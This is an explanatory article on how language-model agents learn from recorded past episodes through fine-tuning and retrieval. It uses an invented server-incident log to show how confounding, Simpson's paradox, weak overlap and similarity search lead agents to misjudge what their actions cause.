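# Why learning from similar past episodes leads language-model agents to mistake correlation for causation

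## How language-model agents learn from recorded episodes

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it reads what has happened so far, then issues a command or calls a tool, until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. A language model on its own keeps nothing from one task to the next, so developers commonly supply records of earlier attempts, either as training data or as examples in the prompt. Those records show which actions an agent or a person took and what happened afterwards, but often not why. A model that learns from them can attribute a result to an action that did not cause it, or repeat an action in a situation that does not call for it.

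### One episode, step by step

Many researchers test agents in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores. The agent receives an instruction, for example to chill a tomato and put it on the counter, and a short description of the kitchen. It outputs a command to go to the table, and the simulator replies with a list of what is there. With further commands, the agent takes the tomato, goes to the fridge, cools the tomato, walks to the counter and puts the tomato down. The simulator then signals success.

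Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, write one step of this loop as $L(q, M, o_i) \rightarrow a_i$. The language model $L$ takes the instruction $q$, the text in its memory $M$ and the current observation $o_i$, and returns an action $a_i$. The action moves the environment from state $s_i$ to state $s_{i+1}$, which produces the next observation. The loop ends when the model outputs a stop action or reaches the step limit. The model receives $o_i$ but never $s_i$, so facts about the kitchen, server or customer can affect the outcome without appearing in any observation.

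An episode is the record of one such attempt, which papers usually call a trajectory. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an ordered list of observation–action pairs, $(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)$. Many systems also record the instruction and whether the attempt succeeded. The list of pairs doesn't explain why the agent chose each action over the alternatives.

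### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Past episodes can influence an agent's new decisions by changing the model's weights or its input. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods on the same small open models.

For fine-tuning, they started from episodes that a scripted expert had produced, kept the successful ones, and trained the model to predict each recorded action from everything that preceded it. Training of this kind minimises

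$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the recorded action. Researchers call this imitation, behavioural cloning or (for language models) supervised fine-tuning. The result of the episode appears nowhere in the expression. Success matters only because someone decided which episodes to train on.

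Retrieval does not change the language model's weights. An embedding model first converts each stored episode into a vector $e_i$, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. When a new task arrives, the same model computes its vector $\phi(q)$. The program then adds the $K$ episodes with the highest dot product $\phi(q) \cdot e_i$ to the system prompt, marking them as successes or failures if that information is available. The simpler version searches once, at the start, and compares only task descriptions. A "dynamic" version searches again at every step, using the current episode so far.

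The table gives success rates in percent for one of the four models, Ministral 3-8B, with $K = 2$. ScienceWorld is a similar simulation with school-science tasks. The model trained only on "easy" task types, so the "hard" ones were new to it.

| Method | ALFWorld easy | ALFWorld hard | ScienceWorld easy | ScienceWorld hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval only | 54.8 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
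| Fine-tuning only | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then retrieval at test time | 97.3 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with retrieved episodes in the training prompts | 97.3 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 |

With neither training nor retrieval, the same model solved about 8% of the easy ALFWorld tasks and none of the hard ones, so both methods help. Fine-tuning nearly solves the types of household task it covers but does much worse on new types. Retrieval scores higher on new types, but the comparison favors it because the store contained expert episodes of the hard tasks, while the fine-tuned model had never seen any. When Ferraz and colleagues left only easy-task episodes in the store, success with retrieval alone on the hard ALFWorld tasks fell from about 48% to 11%, so most of the benefit came from having episodes of similar tasks in the store.

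The routes also differ in upkeep. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 218 papers and describes the usual tradeoff. Updating the weights takes more training and can overwrite older knowledge, while updating an external store only means editing an entry. But retrieval from a store takes time and prompt space, and it can bring back the wrong entries. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), most production agents, including coding assistants and customer-service bots, use a prompt plus a searchable store.

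### From Reflexion to current memory systems

Early systems stored very little. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a short critique of each failed attempt and added it to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. The agent usually kept one to three critiques in memory. With them it solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 rounds of retrying, but the critiques did not carry over to other tasks.

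*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) added a way to carry experience from one task to another. Its agent practises on a set of training tasks and keeps its attempts, including failures. It extracts general tips from these attempts, partly by comparing a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. For a new task, it also retrieves the successful episodes whose tasks are most similar. Zhao and colleagues write that, given a close enough match, the agent "only needs to closely imitate the successful trajectory". This is right if the reasons behind the stored actions also hold for the new task, but a similarity score between task descriptions does not measure whether they do.

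Wang and colleagues' Agent Workflow Memory stores routines instead of whole episodes. A language model reads past episodes, extracts recurring sub-tasks, and replaces specifics with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes a generic product name. In the version that learns as it works, a second model judges each attempt, and the system makes routines only from those judged successful. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, this version solved 35.5%, compared with 23.5% for the best previously published autonomous agent.

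Luo and colleagues sort later systems by how much they process the episodes. Some keep them raw, with one entry per attempt. Others keep critiques or corrected versions of single episodes, as Reflexion did. The most processed stores hold rules or skills that a model has drawn from many similar episodes. Luo and colleagues see this approach as a coherent research direction only since the second half of 2025. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) cites two surveys that found most systems still store raw or lightly processed text. The episodic memory in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains past interactions, successful action sequences to use as examples, and failures with notes on their root causes.

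Newer designs depart further from the raw log. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) stores time-stamped summaries of events together with facts about who did what and when. The agent in *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) rewrites its experience as Python code about objects and procedures, and tries to leave out incidental details such as where an object was. Deciding which details are incidental is a causal judgement, and the model has to make it from the same episodes.

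Most external stores find their entries by similarity. Du objects that this retrieves records that look like the current problem, when the record that explains the problem may look quite different, such as a settings change weeks before a crash. Even if the agent finds the right record, what that record can establish is a separate problem.

### Passive and active learning

In active learning, the learner chooses an action to find something out, for example flipping a switch to see what it does. Passive learning is learning from episodes whose actions the learner did not choose for that purpose, as in imitation or reading retrieved episodes. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) calls passive learning "inherently limited", but also shows that it can teach strategies for experimenting, which the learner can use once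 it can act.

An agent's record of its own actions is usually observational data to anyone who reads it later, including the same agent, even though the agent did act. Suppose an agent looks after a web service. When the service goes down, the agent reads the error log, then restarts the service if the trouble is a passing overload or calls an engineer if the database is corrupt. After each restart, it saves a one-line summary to memory: "service down, restarted, service back up." These entries make restarting look like a reliable cure for outages. But the agent restarted the service only when the trouble was of a kind that clears up easily, perhaps even by itself, and the summary omits the log line that led it to restart. The entries therefore show only what followed when an agent with some reason to restart the service did so.

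If the log line had survived, a careful reader could compare overloads with overloads. So a lot depends on how often the deciding reason goes missing, and the systems above offer several ways for that to happen:

- Repeated summarising drops rare details. Du's example is an instruction never to call the production database directly, which may survive one round of compression and vanish by the third.
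- The reason can sit in the stored episode without affecting the search. A search that compares only task descriptions will match "service down" with "service down" whatever the error logs contained.
- Retrieved episodes can themselves be the reason for an action. When Ferraz and colleagues' agent searches again at every step, new episodes replace the old ones in the prompt, while the actions that the old ones supported stay there.

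The routines in Agent Workflow Memory include the model's written reasoning. Saving this reasoning helps only to the extent that it mentions what actually determined the action.

Sometimes choosing at random between restarting and waiting would help more, because those incidents would then amount to a small experiment. An agent trying to finish its task has little reason to choose at random, and the usual settings can prevent it. Ferraz and colleagues ran their models with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so the same prompt leads to the same action every time and the log never records what the alternative would have done. The conclusions an agent draws from its log can also limit what it records later. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call to an outside service always fails, so it stops making the call and never collects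 the evidence that would correct it.

### Causes, confounders and colliders

*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) ties causation to the ability to intervene. On this view, a *cause* is something one could change to change something else. For example, flipping a switch usually turns on the light.

A *causal graph* is a drawing of cause-and-effect relations, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph for a street in bad weather might be rain → wet road → longer braking distance. A missing arrow means that one variable does not directly cause another. Here, no arrow runs from wet road to rain, because hosing down the road does not make it rain.

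A *confounder* is a common cause of an action and an outcome, which makes the two correlate beyond any effect of the action. In Lange and Kording's example, the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Aptitude both shortens the work and raises the grade, so telling a struggling student to work less would be bad advice. Discovering this requires outside knowledge of how the variables relate or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions, because more data of the same kind would not reveal it. In the web-service example, the type of fault is the confounder because it determines both whether the agent restarts the service and whether the service recovers.

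The notation $do(a)$ means setting the action to $a$ from outside, regardless of what would normally have decided it. A low barometer reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. In symbols, $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading})$ is high, while $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading}))$ is the ordinary chance of a storm. Counting outcomes in an episode log gives the first kind of probability, but an agent needs the second kind to decide what to do next.

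A *collider* is a variable with two or more causes, and selecting cases by its value makes those causes correlate among the selected cases. Suppose a café survives if it has good food or a good location. Among the survivors, those in bad locations tend to have good food, even if food and location are unrelated across all the cafés that ever opened. Keeping only successful episodes in an agent's memory selects cases in the same way.

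### What an action causes, and what prompted it

In a causal graph of the web service, the arrows leaving "restart" show what restarting does to the service, and the arrows entering it show what led the agent, or the engineer whose episodes the agent learned from, to restart.

In a causal graph, the arrows out of an action lead to its effects, and the arrows into it come from whatever made the demonstrator take it. A system that ranks actions by how often success followed them is estimating their effects, possibly badly. An imitator needs to get the causes of the action right, because imitation training scores the model on predicting the action and ignores what came of it. Retrieval can involve both effects and causes, because the retrieved episodes supply actions to copy and often success marks to draw conclusions from.

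A model can be right about why the engineer acted and wrong about what the action did, or the reverse. Suppose overloads mostly happen in the evening, and a model trained on the engineer's episodes learns to restart the service whenever it goes down in the evening. Restarting may well fix overloads, but the model is relying on the wrong cue and will also restart during an evening database failure. Another model might learn correctly that the engineer restarted because of an overload warning, but be wrong to think the restart helped, if overloads pass on their own. An experiment that shows one of these errors is therefore not evidence of the other. The errors also need different remedies. Restarting during some overloads, chosen at random, and waiting out the others would show what restarting does, but not why the engineer used to do it.

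## Why recorded success rates misstate what actions do

Recorded success rates can be misleading enough to rank the worse action first. This section uses an invented log with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

An agent that looks after a company's servers has handled 1,000 incidents, half of them mild and half severe. Each time, it either restarted the server or rolled the software back to the previous version. The agent could tell from the alerts how severe an incident was, and it mostly restarted in mild incidents and rolled back in severe ones. The log records each action and its result, but not the severity of the incident.

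| | Restart | Rollback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild incidents | 405 of 450 fixed (90%) | 48 of 50 fixed (96%) |
| Severe incidents | 10 of 50 fixed (20%) | 270 of 450 fixed (60%) |
| All incidents, as logged | 415 of 500 fixed (83%) | 318 of 500 fixed (63.6%) |

Rollbacks did better than restarts in both mild and severe incidents. Their overall success rate is almost 20 points lower because the agent used them mainly on incidents that were hard to fix. Someone who reads the log sees only the overall rates in the bottom row.

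At the rates in the table, restarting in every incident would have fixed 450 of the 500 mild ones and 100 of the 500 severe ones, or 55% in all. Rolling back every time would have fixed 480 and 300, or 78%. The agent actually used a mixture of the two and fixed 733 incidents, or 73.3%. So an agent that learned from this log to restart everywhere would fix far fewer incidents than the agent that wrote it.

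### Observing an action and setting it

The logged rates and the corrected ones use the same four percentages with different weights. Let $a$ be the action, $y$ a successful fix and $z$ the severity. Then

$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_z P(y \mid a, z)\,P(z \mid a)$$

$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(y \mid a, z)\,P(z)$$

Nine in ten restarts took place in mild incidents, so the first formula gives $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.83$ for restarting. Half of all incidents were mild, so the second gives $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. For rollbacks, the first formula gives $0.96 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.636$ and the second gives $0.96 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.78$.

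The second formula is the adjustment formula, and applying it is called back-door adjustment. Judea Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell derive it in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook. Setting the action from outside removes every arrow into it in the causal graph, here the arrow from severity to the choice of action. The mix of mild and severe incidents is still $P(z)$, because the choice of action does not change how severe an incident was to begin with. The chance of a fix for a given action and severity is still $P(y \mid a, z)$, because the servers respond the same way however the action is chosen. Severity and action are now independent, so the formula weights each severity by $P(z)$ instead of $P(z \mid a)$.

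The back-door criterion defines which choices of $z$ make the formula valid. A back-door path is a chain of arrows between the action and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the action; the other arrows can point either way. The example has one such path, action ← severity → fix. The variables in $z$ must block every back-door path, and none of them may be an effect of the action. Holding fixed a common cause or an intermediate variable in a causal chain blocks a path, but holding a collider fixed can open a path that was blocked. The formula also needs overlap, because there is no data for estimating $P(y \mid a, z)$ if the agent never took action $a$ at severity $z$.

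The formula can adjust for a variable other than the confounder. In one of the chapter's examples, socioeconomic status affects both a patient's weight and whether the patient takes a drug, and weight affects recovery. The study recorded weight but not socioeconomic status, and adjusting for weight is enough because the only back-door path runs through it. Similarly, if severity in the server example influenced the agent only through the text of the alert, the path is action ← alert ← severity → fix, and we can make the correction from a log that kept the alerts, even if nobody measured severity.

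Records of an agent's own actions can be more complete than records of people's. An engineer may act on a phone call that no one wrote down, but a language model's choice depends on its weights, its prompt and the randomness in sampling. A log of complete prompts from one unchanged model would therefore, in principle, contain everything that needs adjusting for. But complete prompts hardly ever repeat. With greedy decoding, the same prompt always leads to the same action, so no prompt has both a restart and a rollback to compare.

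If a coin toss had decided between restart and rollback, no arrow would enter the action in the causal graph. $P(z \mid a)$ would then equal $P(z)$, so the logged success rates would estimate the actions' effects without further correction.

*The Effects of Interventions* also shows how an effect can sometimes be estimated when the confounder is unrecorded. Its example uses made-up data on 800,000 people in which 15% of smokers and 90.25% of nonsmokers have lung cancer, and an unrecorded gene might influence both smoking and cancer. The data also record tar in the lungs. If smoking affects cancer only through tar, and the gene does not directly affect tar, one can estimate smoking's effect on tar and tar's effect on cancer separately, then combine them. With the chapter's numbers, smoking *raises* the risk from about 50% to 55%. Using this "front-door" method on the server log would require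 a recorded intermediate step that carries the whole effect of the action and that severity does not directly affect. Most incident logs probably lack such a step.

Even when the log includes severity, the correction assumes that one incident's treatment does not affect another's outcome. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) states this assumption and notes that it can fail when units compete for resources. It could easily fail for servers. A rollback might remove a bug that would have caused outages the following week, but if each incident is logged as a separate trial, the rollback's recorded success rate would not include that benefit.

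### The same counts with a different story

The reversal in the incident log is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association between two variables in the whole dataset changes sign within every subgroup. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) traces the name to a 1951 technical paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described related effects around 1900. Confounding can also distort results without reversing them. If the agent's habits had been less extreme, its log might have ranked the actions correctly but still misstated the gap between them.

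Pearl argues that the result seems paradoxical because people have a sound causal intuition that an action must raise the chance of success overall if it raises the chance in every subgroup and does not change the subgroups' sizes. He calls this a "sure-thing" theorem. Rolling back beats restarting in both kinds of incident and does not change the mix of incidents, so it must be better on average. The 83% and 63.6% are correct as proportions, but it is a mistake to read them as the effects of the actions.

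Splitting the table can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the same counts were split by whether the error rate was low or high an hour after the action, instead of by whether the incident was mild or severe. Suppose also that the agent chose between restarting and rolling back by coin toss. Now 90% of restarts lead to a low error rate, against 10% of rollbacks, and a low error rate helps to get the incident fixed. Rollbacks still have the higher success rate in both rows, because the counts haven't changed. But restarts work by lowering the error rate, so comparing only incidents with equal error rates afterwards would remove their main benefit. In this version, the overall success rates of 83% and 63.6% are the true effects, and restarting is the better action.

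Splitting incidents by a field recorded before the action can also bias success rates. Suppose the length of the chat thread before the action depends on who is on duty and how complex the fault is. The person on duty otherwise affects only which action the agent takes, and the complexity otherwise affects only whether the action works. The success rates over all incidents are then correct, but splitting the incidents by thread length, which is a collider, would bias them.

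Adding every available variable to the comparison does not reliably bring a developer closer to the truth. Pearl gives a causal graph with five such variables in which the correct answer switches between the combined and the split data each time the analyst adds another one. Choosing between them requires knowing how the variables came about, because two causal explanations that call for opposite actions can fit the same table equally well.

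### What more episodes of the same kind can settle

With 500 restarts, the 95% margin of error around the logged 83% is about 3.3 percentage points. With a log of a million incidents, it would be about 0.1 points, but the estimate would still be near 83% and the effect of restarting would still be 55%. A larger log reduces only the error due to chance, so it would not close this gap, which comes from how the agent chose.

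No analysis of the two logged columns can solve this problem. Imagine a second company where severity makes no difference, the agent chooses between restarting and rolling back by coin toss, and restarts and rollbacks fix 83% and 63.6% of incidents. Its log would look the same as the first company's however many incidents were recorded, yet rolling back is better by 23 points in the first company and restarting is better by 19.4 points in the second. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls difficulties of this kind identification problems, which persist however large the sample grows.

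One can still ask what the log rules out. The unknown part is what would have happened had the agent taken the other action. The log shows that 415 of the 500 restarted incidents ended in a fix. It has no information about what restarting would have done in the 500 that the agent rolled back. At worst it would have fixed none of those, and at best all of them. Manski introduced the resulting bounds in 1990. For an outcome between 0 and 1 they are

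$$P(y \mid a)\,P(a) \;\le\; P(y \mid do(a)) \;\le\; P(y \mid a)\,P(a) + \bigl(1 - P(a)\bigr)$$

and their width is the share of cases that got a different action. For restarting they run from 41.5% to 91.5%, and for rolling back from 31.8% to 81.8%. The true values, 55% and 78%, lie inside. The ranges overlap over most of their length, so the log alone cannot rank the two actions.

With two actions and a yes-or-no result, the ranges always overlap, whatever the numbers in the example. The upper limit for restarting counts every rolled-back incident as a success, while the lower limit for rolling back counts only the rolled-back incidents that ended in a fix, so the first can never fall below the second. The same holds with the actions swapped. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the data halve the range of possible differences between the two actions' success rates, from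 a width of 2 to a width of 1, but that the remaining range is still uninformative.

An analyst who wants a ranking has to add an assumption. If rolling back would have fixed every incident that restarting fixed or could have fixed, the range for restarting shrinks to 41.5–73.3% and the range for rolling back to 73.3–81.8%, which puts rolling back ahead. But the opposite assumption, that restarting works wherever rolling back does, fits the log equally well and puts restarting ahead, at 73.3–91.5% against 31.8–73.3%. The ranking therefore depends on which assumption the analyst chooses. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

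The bounds can also be wrong if they assume that the agent picked, in each incident, an action that would work if either would. *A First Course in Causal Inference* lists a version of this assumption among those that narrow the bounds. In the example, it would cap both actions' success rates at 73.3%, which rules out the correct figure of 78% for rolling back. The agent sensibly saved rolling back, the stronger remedy, for the harder incidents, but it did not know that rolling back was also slightly better for the easy ones.

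Taking the logged rates at face value also requires the strong assumption that restarting would have fixed 83% of the incidents that the agent handled with a rollback. Nine in ten of those incidents were severe, and by the rates in the first table, restarting would actually have fixed 27% of them.

Comparing decision-makers who choose differently can narrow the range of possible success rates. Manski gives an example with three clinicians whose records, taken separately, bound the survival rate under a treatment at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If it is credible that their patients would respond alike, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 50–60%. Several agents that draw incidents from the same queue but differ in how readily they restart would provide the same kind of evidence. An agent that rolled back every time would show exactly how often rolling back works, because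 all of its incidents would record that outcome. The comparison fails if a dispatcher sends the hard incidents to one agent and the easy ones to another.

### Retrieval as matching

Retrieving only episodes that resemble the current task seems to address the problem described so far, because it compares similar cases. Statisticians call this approach *matching*. Rosenbaum and Rubin describe it as selecting a group from a large reserve of untreated cases, with recorded characteristics similar to those of the treated cases, and then comparing the two groups' outcomes.

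Their paper sets out when this works. Let $x$ be the recorded characteristics, $r_1$ and $r_0$ the results a case would have under each of two treatments, and $t$ the treatment it got (1 or 0). They call the treatment assignment *strongly ignorable* when, among cases with the same $x$, the treatment is independent of the pair $(r_1, r_0)$, and when $0 < P(t = 1 \mid x) < 1$. The first condition means that $x$ accounts for all the confounding, and the second is the overlap condition. If both hold, the difference in average results between treated and untreated cases with the same $x$ estimates the effect of the treatment for such cases.

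Rosenbaum and Rubin also proved that it is enough to match on the *propensity score*, the probability of treatment given $x$, instead of on all of $x$. In the incident log, the propensity to restart is 0.9 for mild incidents and 0.1 for severe ones. An equivalent calculation divides each success by the probability of the action taken. The successful restarts then count as $405/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 550$ per thousand incidents, or 55% again. But a propensity score estimated from recorded characteristics corrects only for those characteristics. If the log lacks severity, every incident gets the same score of 0.5 and the correction does nothing.

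Retrieval is a loose form of matching. The search returns the nearest episodes regardless of which actions they contain, and it measures nearness by whatever features the embedding model encodes. To see how closely the retrieved episodes need to match a new incident in severity, suppose the incident is severe and some share of the retrieved episodes are too. Suppose also that, within each severity level, the search returns restarts and rollbacks, and their successes and failures, in the same proportions as in the log. The success rates among many retrieved episodes would then be as follows.

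| Share of retrieved episodes that are severe | Restart | Rollback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (the search ignores severity) | 83% | 64% |
| 70% | 76% | 62% |
| 90% | 55% | 60% |
| 100% | 20% | 60% |

Restarting keeps looking better until about 87% of the retrieved episodes are severe. At 70%, the mild episodes still account for almost four-fifths of the restarts, because the agent hardly ever restarted in severe incidents. A search that matches severity most of the time can therefore still make the worse action look better. Even at 90%, restarting has a 55% success rate in the retrieved episodes, compared with the correct figure of 20% for severe incidents.

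### What a text embedding holds fixed

Incident reports often give severity as a number, such as an error rate or a count of affected users. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well embeddings distinguish numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, one question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and one answer says an investor owns a 20% stake while the other says 5%. A model is right if its embedding of the question is closer to that of the correct answer than to that of the wrong one. Average accuracy across 13 embedding models and 18 ways of writing the numbers was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

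Models built on large language models scored 56%, somewhat better than the 51% for older ones. The best single result was about 74%, for one model on numbers such as 0.8, while the average on four-digit integers was no better than chance. Deng and colleagues suggest that training rewards similarity at the level of whole sentences and neglects numerical details. In their medical example, which resembles the server log, "blood pressure is 120/80 mmHg" and "blood pressure is 180/110 mmHg" have nearly identical wording but very different levels of risk. The test used short synthetic sentences about finance, and real alerts often express severity in words too, so it doesn't show how badly an incident search would do. But the results are a reason not to assume that two episodes with a high similarity score were equally severe.

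*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) gives a theoretical account of when controlling for a text's embedding removes confounding. It assumes a simple model of text in which each document mixes a limited number of topics and draws its words at random from that mixture. Under this model, averaging the vectors of a document's words preserves the mixture, so controlling for the embedding is equivalent to controlling for the mixture. This removes confounding only if the mixture captures the confounding. The model ignores word order, so it treats "the database is down but the cache is up" and "the cache is down but the database is up" as the same document. The proofs concern older word-averaging embeddings, whereas the models that agents use now take word order into account. But controlling for their embeddings still removes confounding only if the vectors represent whatever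 drove both the choice and the result.

*Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) states that matching on a representation of the text gives a biased estimate if two values of a hidden confounder can produce the same representation.

Embeddings can also encode irrelevant features. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports that they carry information about a text's source and language, which distorts measures of similarity between documents. A search over incident reports might therefore rank reports from the same monitoring tool above reports of the same kind of fault. The paper finds that removing the directions in the embedding that predict such a feature improves similarity search, sometimes dramatically. This method needs labels for the feature, and removing the influence of the monitoring tool does not add information about severity.

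Researchers who match documents for causal studies have looked for better measures of similarity. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) points out that if a few known terms capture the confounding, a study can match on those terms directly instead of on the whole text. General measures of text similarity are for confounders that are hard to reduce to keywords. For the server log, matching on a word like "critical" in the alert might be enough. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) instead trains the embedding to keep what predicts the treatment and the outcome, which assumes that the text fully captures the confounding. If nothing in the stored text reflects severity, retrieval cannot filter by it. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) notes this problem for unrecorded confounders in agent memory.

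### When similar episodes contain only one action

Suppose the search matches incidents by severity perfectly, so that every episode it retrieves for a severe incident is also severe. The agent restarted in only one severe incident in ten, so the probability that five retrieved episodes contain no restart is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. With two retrieved episodes, the number Ferraz and colleagues used in their main comparison, the probability is 81%. The agent would need to retrieve 29 severe episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one restart.

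The model could learn little from a single restart. In a severe incident, that restart has a one in five chance of having worked. If it did, the prompt would show one success in one attempt for restarts, next to rollbacks that failed four times in ten. If the prompt contains no restarts, it offers no evidence about restarting, and the model might copy the rollback simply because it is the only action shown. That happens to be the right choice in a severe incident, but in a mild one the same process favors restarting, which is slightly worse.

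Rosenbaum and Rubin's results also require each group of matched cases to include at least one case with each treatment. In this example, overlap holds in the full log, where 50 of the 500 severe incidents had a restart, but fails in most small samples from it. The problem gets worse as each case is described in more detail. Rosenbaum and Rubin observe that, unless $x$ takes only a few values, most values of $x$ in the data will occur with only one treatment. In *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*, a later comment on their own paper, they write that close matching on every component of a high-dimensional $x$ is generally impossible.

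When an agent searches its memory with a coarse measure of similarity, it finds plenty of episodes for both actions but mixes mild incidents with severe ones, while a finer measure separates them but leaves too few episodes to compare. Statisticians can ease this problem by matching on the propensity score, a single number that estimates how likely an action was given the circumstances, instead of on hundreds of variables. Ordinary retrieval ranks episodes only by how similar they are to the current task, without accounting for how likely each action was.

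Overlap can also fail in the whole log. The more consistently an agent follows its own rule, the less evidence its log contains about whether the rule is good. If the agent had rolled back in every severe incident, the log would contain no severe restarts for retrieval to find, and back-door adjustment would have no success rate to use for them. The worst-case reasoning would then apply only to the severe half. Restarting would fix 90% of the mild incidents and between none and all of the severe ones, so its overall success rate would lie between 45% and 95%.

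### Case-based decision theory

Economists formalized the idea of choosing by similar cases well before language-model agents existed. In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed that people often judge an act by how it turned out in similar situations. Their theory is meant for decisions where nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. For example, a couple choosing a nanny would ask each candidate for references and give more weight to those from families like their own.

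In the fuller treatment by Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, a case is a triple $(q, a, r)$: a past problem, the act someone chose and the result. The memory $M$ is the set of cases the decision maker knows. A function $s(p, q)$ between 0 and 1 gives the similarity of the new problem $p$ to the old problem $q$, and $u(r)$ gives the value of a result. The score of an act is

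$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r) \in M} s(p, q)\,u(r)$$

and the decision maker picks the act with the highest score. The sum runs only over cases in which someone chose $a$. An act with no cases scores zero. There is also an averaged version, $V(a)$, which divides each similarity by the total similarity of the cases for that act.

A retrieving agent would do something close to this if it took its stored episodes at face value, with the embedding's dot product as $s$. The section "What agents do with the episodes they retrieve" covers the evidence on how language models actually use the episodes in their prompts.

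Without severity in the log, all 1,000 incidents are equally similar to a new one. If a fix is worth 1 and a failure 0, restarting scores $U = 415$ and rolling back scores 318, with averages $V$ of 0.83 and 0.636. These averages equal the logged success rates, so they have the same bias. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that expected utility theory evaluates every act in every possible state of the world, while their formula evaluates each act over a different set of cases. They present this as a mathematical difference, but it also allows the bias. If the decision maker chose restarts for easy problems, the formula evaluates restarting on easy problems.

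The averaged formula shows exactly where the old habit enters. Write $s(p,z)$ for the average similarity between the new incident and stored incidents of severity $z$. In a large log, if similarity within a severity level is unrelated to the action and the result, then

$$V(a) = \sum_z P(y \mid a, z)\,w_a(z), \qquad w_a(z) = \frac{s(p,z)\,P(z)\,P(a \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} s(p,z')\,P(z')\,P(a \mid z')}$$

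The factor $P(a \mid z)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ at severity $z$. It doesn't depend on what the action achieves, but it gives restarts and rollbacks different weights for the same new incident. If similarity is zero for every severity except the right one, the factor cancels and $V$ is correct. If similarity is highest for the right severity but not zero for the others, the factor doesn't cancel, which is why restarting looked better in the retrieval table until the search was almost perfect.

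Gilboa and Schmeidler's foreign policy example has the same structure. In it, President Clinton is considering military intervention in Bosnia. He judges "send in troops" by cases such as Vietnam and the Gulf War, and "do nothing" by cases in which no one intervened. Presidents presumably did not choose at random which conflicts to stay out of, so the record of doing nothing comes from conflicts where staying out seemed acceptable. A good similarity function would have to account for whatever made it seem acceptable.

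The summed score $U$ also has a problem separate from confounding. Suppose the incident is mild and similarity works perfectly, so only the 500 mild cases count. Restarting scores 405 and rolling back scores 48, although rolling back has the higher success rate. Restarting scores higher only because the agent did it more often. Gilboa and Schmeidler discuss this problem using an act that yielded 1 on each of ten occasions and another that yielded 4 on each of two. The totals are 10 and 8, so the first act ranks higher. Their solution is for the decision maker to subtract a standard, called the *aspiration level*, from every result. With an aspiration level of 2, the totals become −10 and 4, and the second act ranks higher.

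In the mild incidents, an aspiration level above about 0.89 would also put rolling back ahead. Changing the aspiration level would not help with the log that lacks severity, because each action there has 500 cases. Subtracting a constant from every result lowers both totals equally, so restarting stays 97 points ahead. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a suitable rule for adjusting the aspiration level leads to the best choice in the long run, but their proof is for a problem that recurs in exactly the same way, and this log makes mild and severe incidents look the same when they are different problems.

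Under the theory, an act that has reached the aspiration level has a positive score, and untried acts have a score of zero. If the first act always succeeds, the decision maker repeats it forever, even if an untried act is much better. Every new case then records the same act, so the memory loses overlap as it grows.

Gilboa and Schmeidler allow memory to include hypothetical cases, which record outcomes for actions that were not taken. In their example, Jane takes road A to the airport, arrives on time, and learns on the way that road B was closed. She can store a hypothetical case in which she took road B and arrived late. An agent could likewise add to its memory that a rollback would have fixed a certain incident. Jane's hypothetical case is reliable because she knows how a closed road affects a journey. The agent would need comparable knowledge of how rollbacks affect servers, which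 it cannot get from its log of successes and failures.

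## What is lost when only successful episodes are kept

The server log in the previous section included failures as well as fixes, but many systems delete the failures. Agent Workflow Memory does this, and *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Synapse, which stores whole episodes, also keeps only successes.

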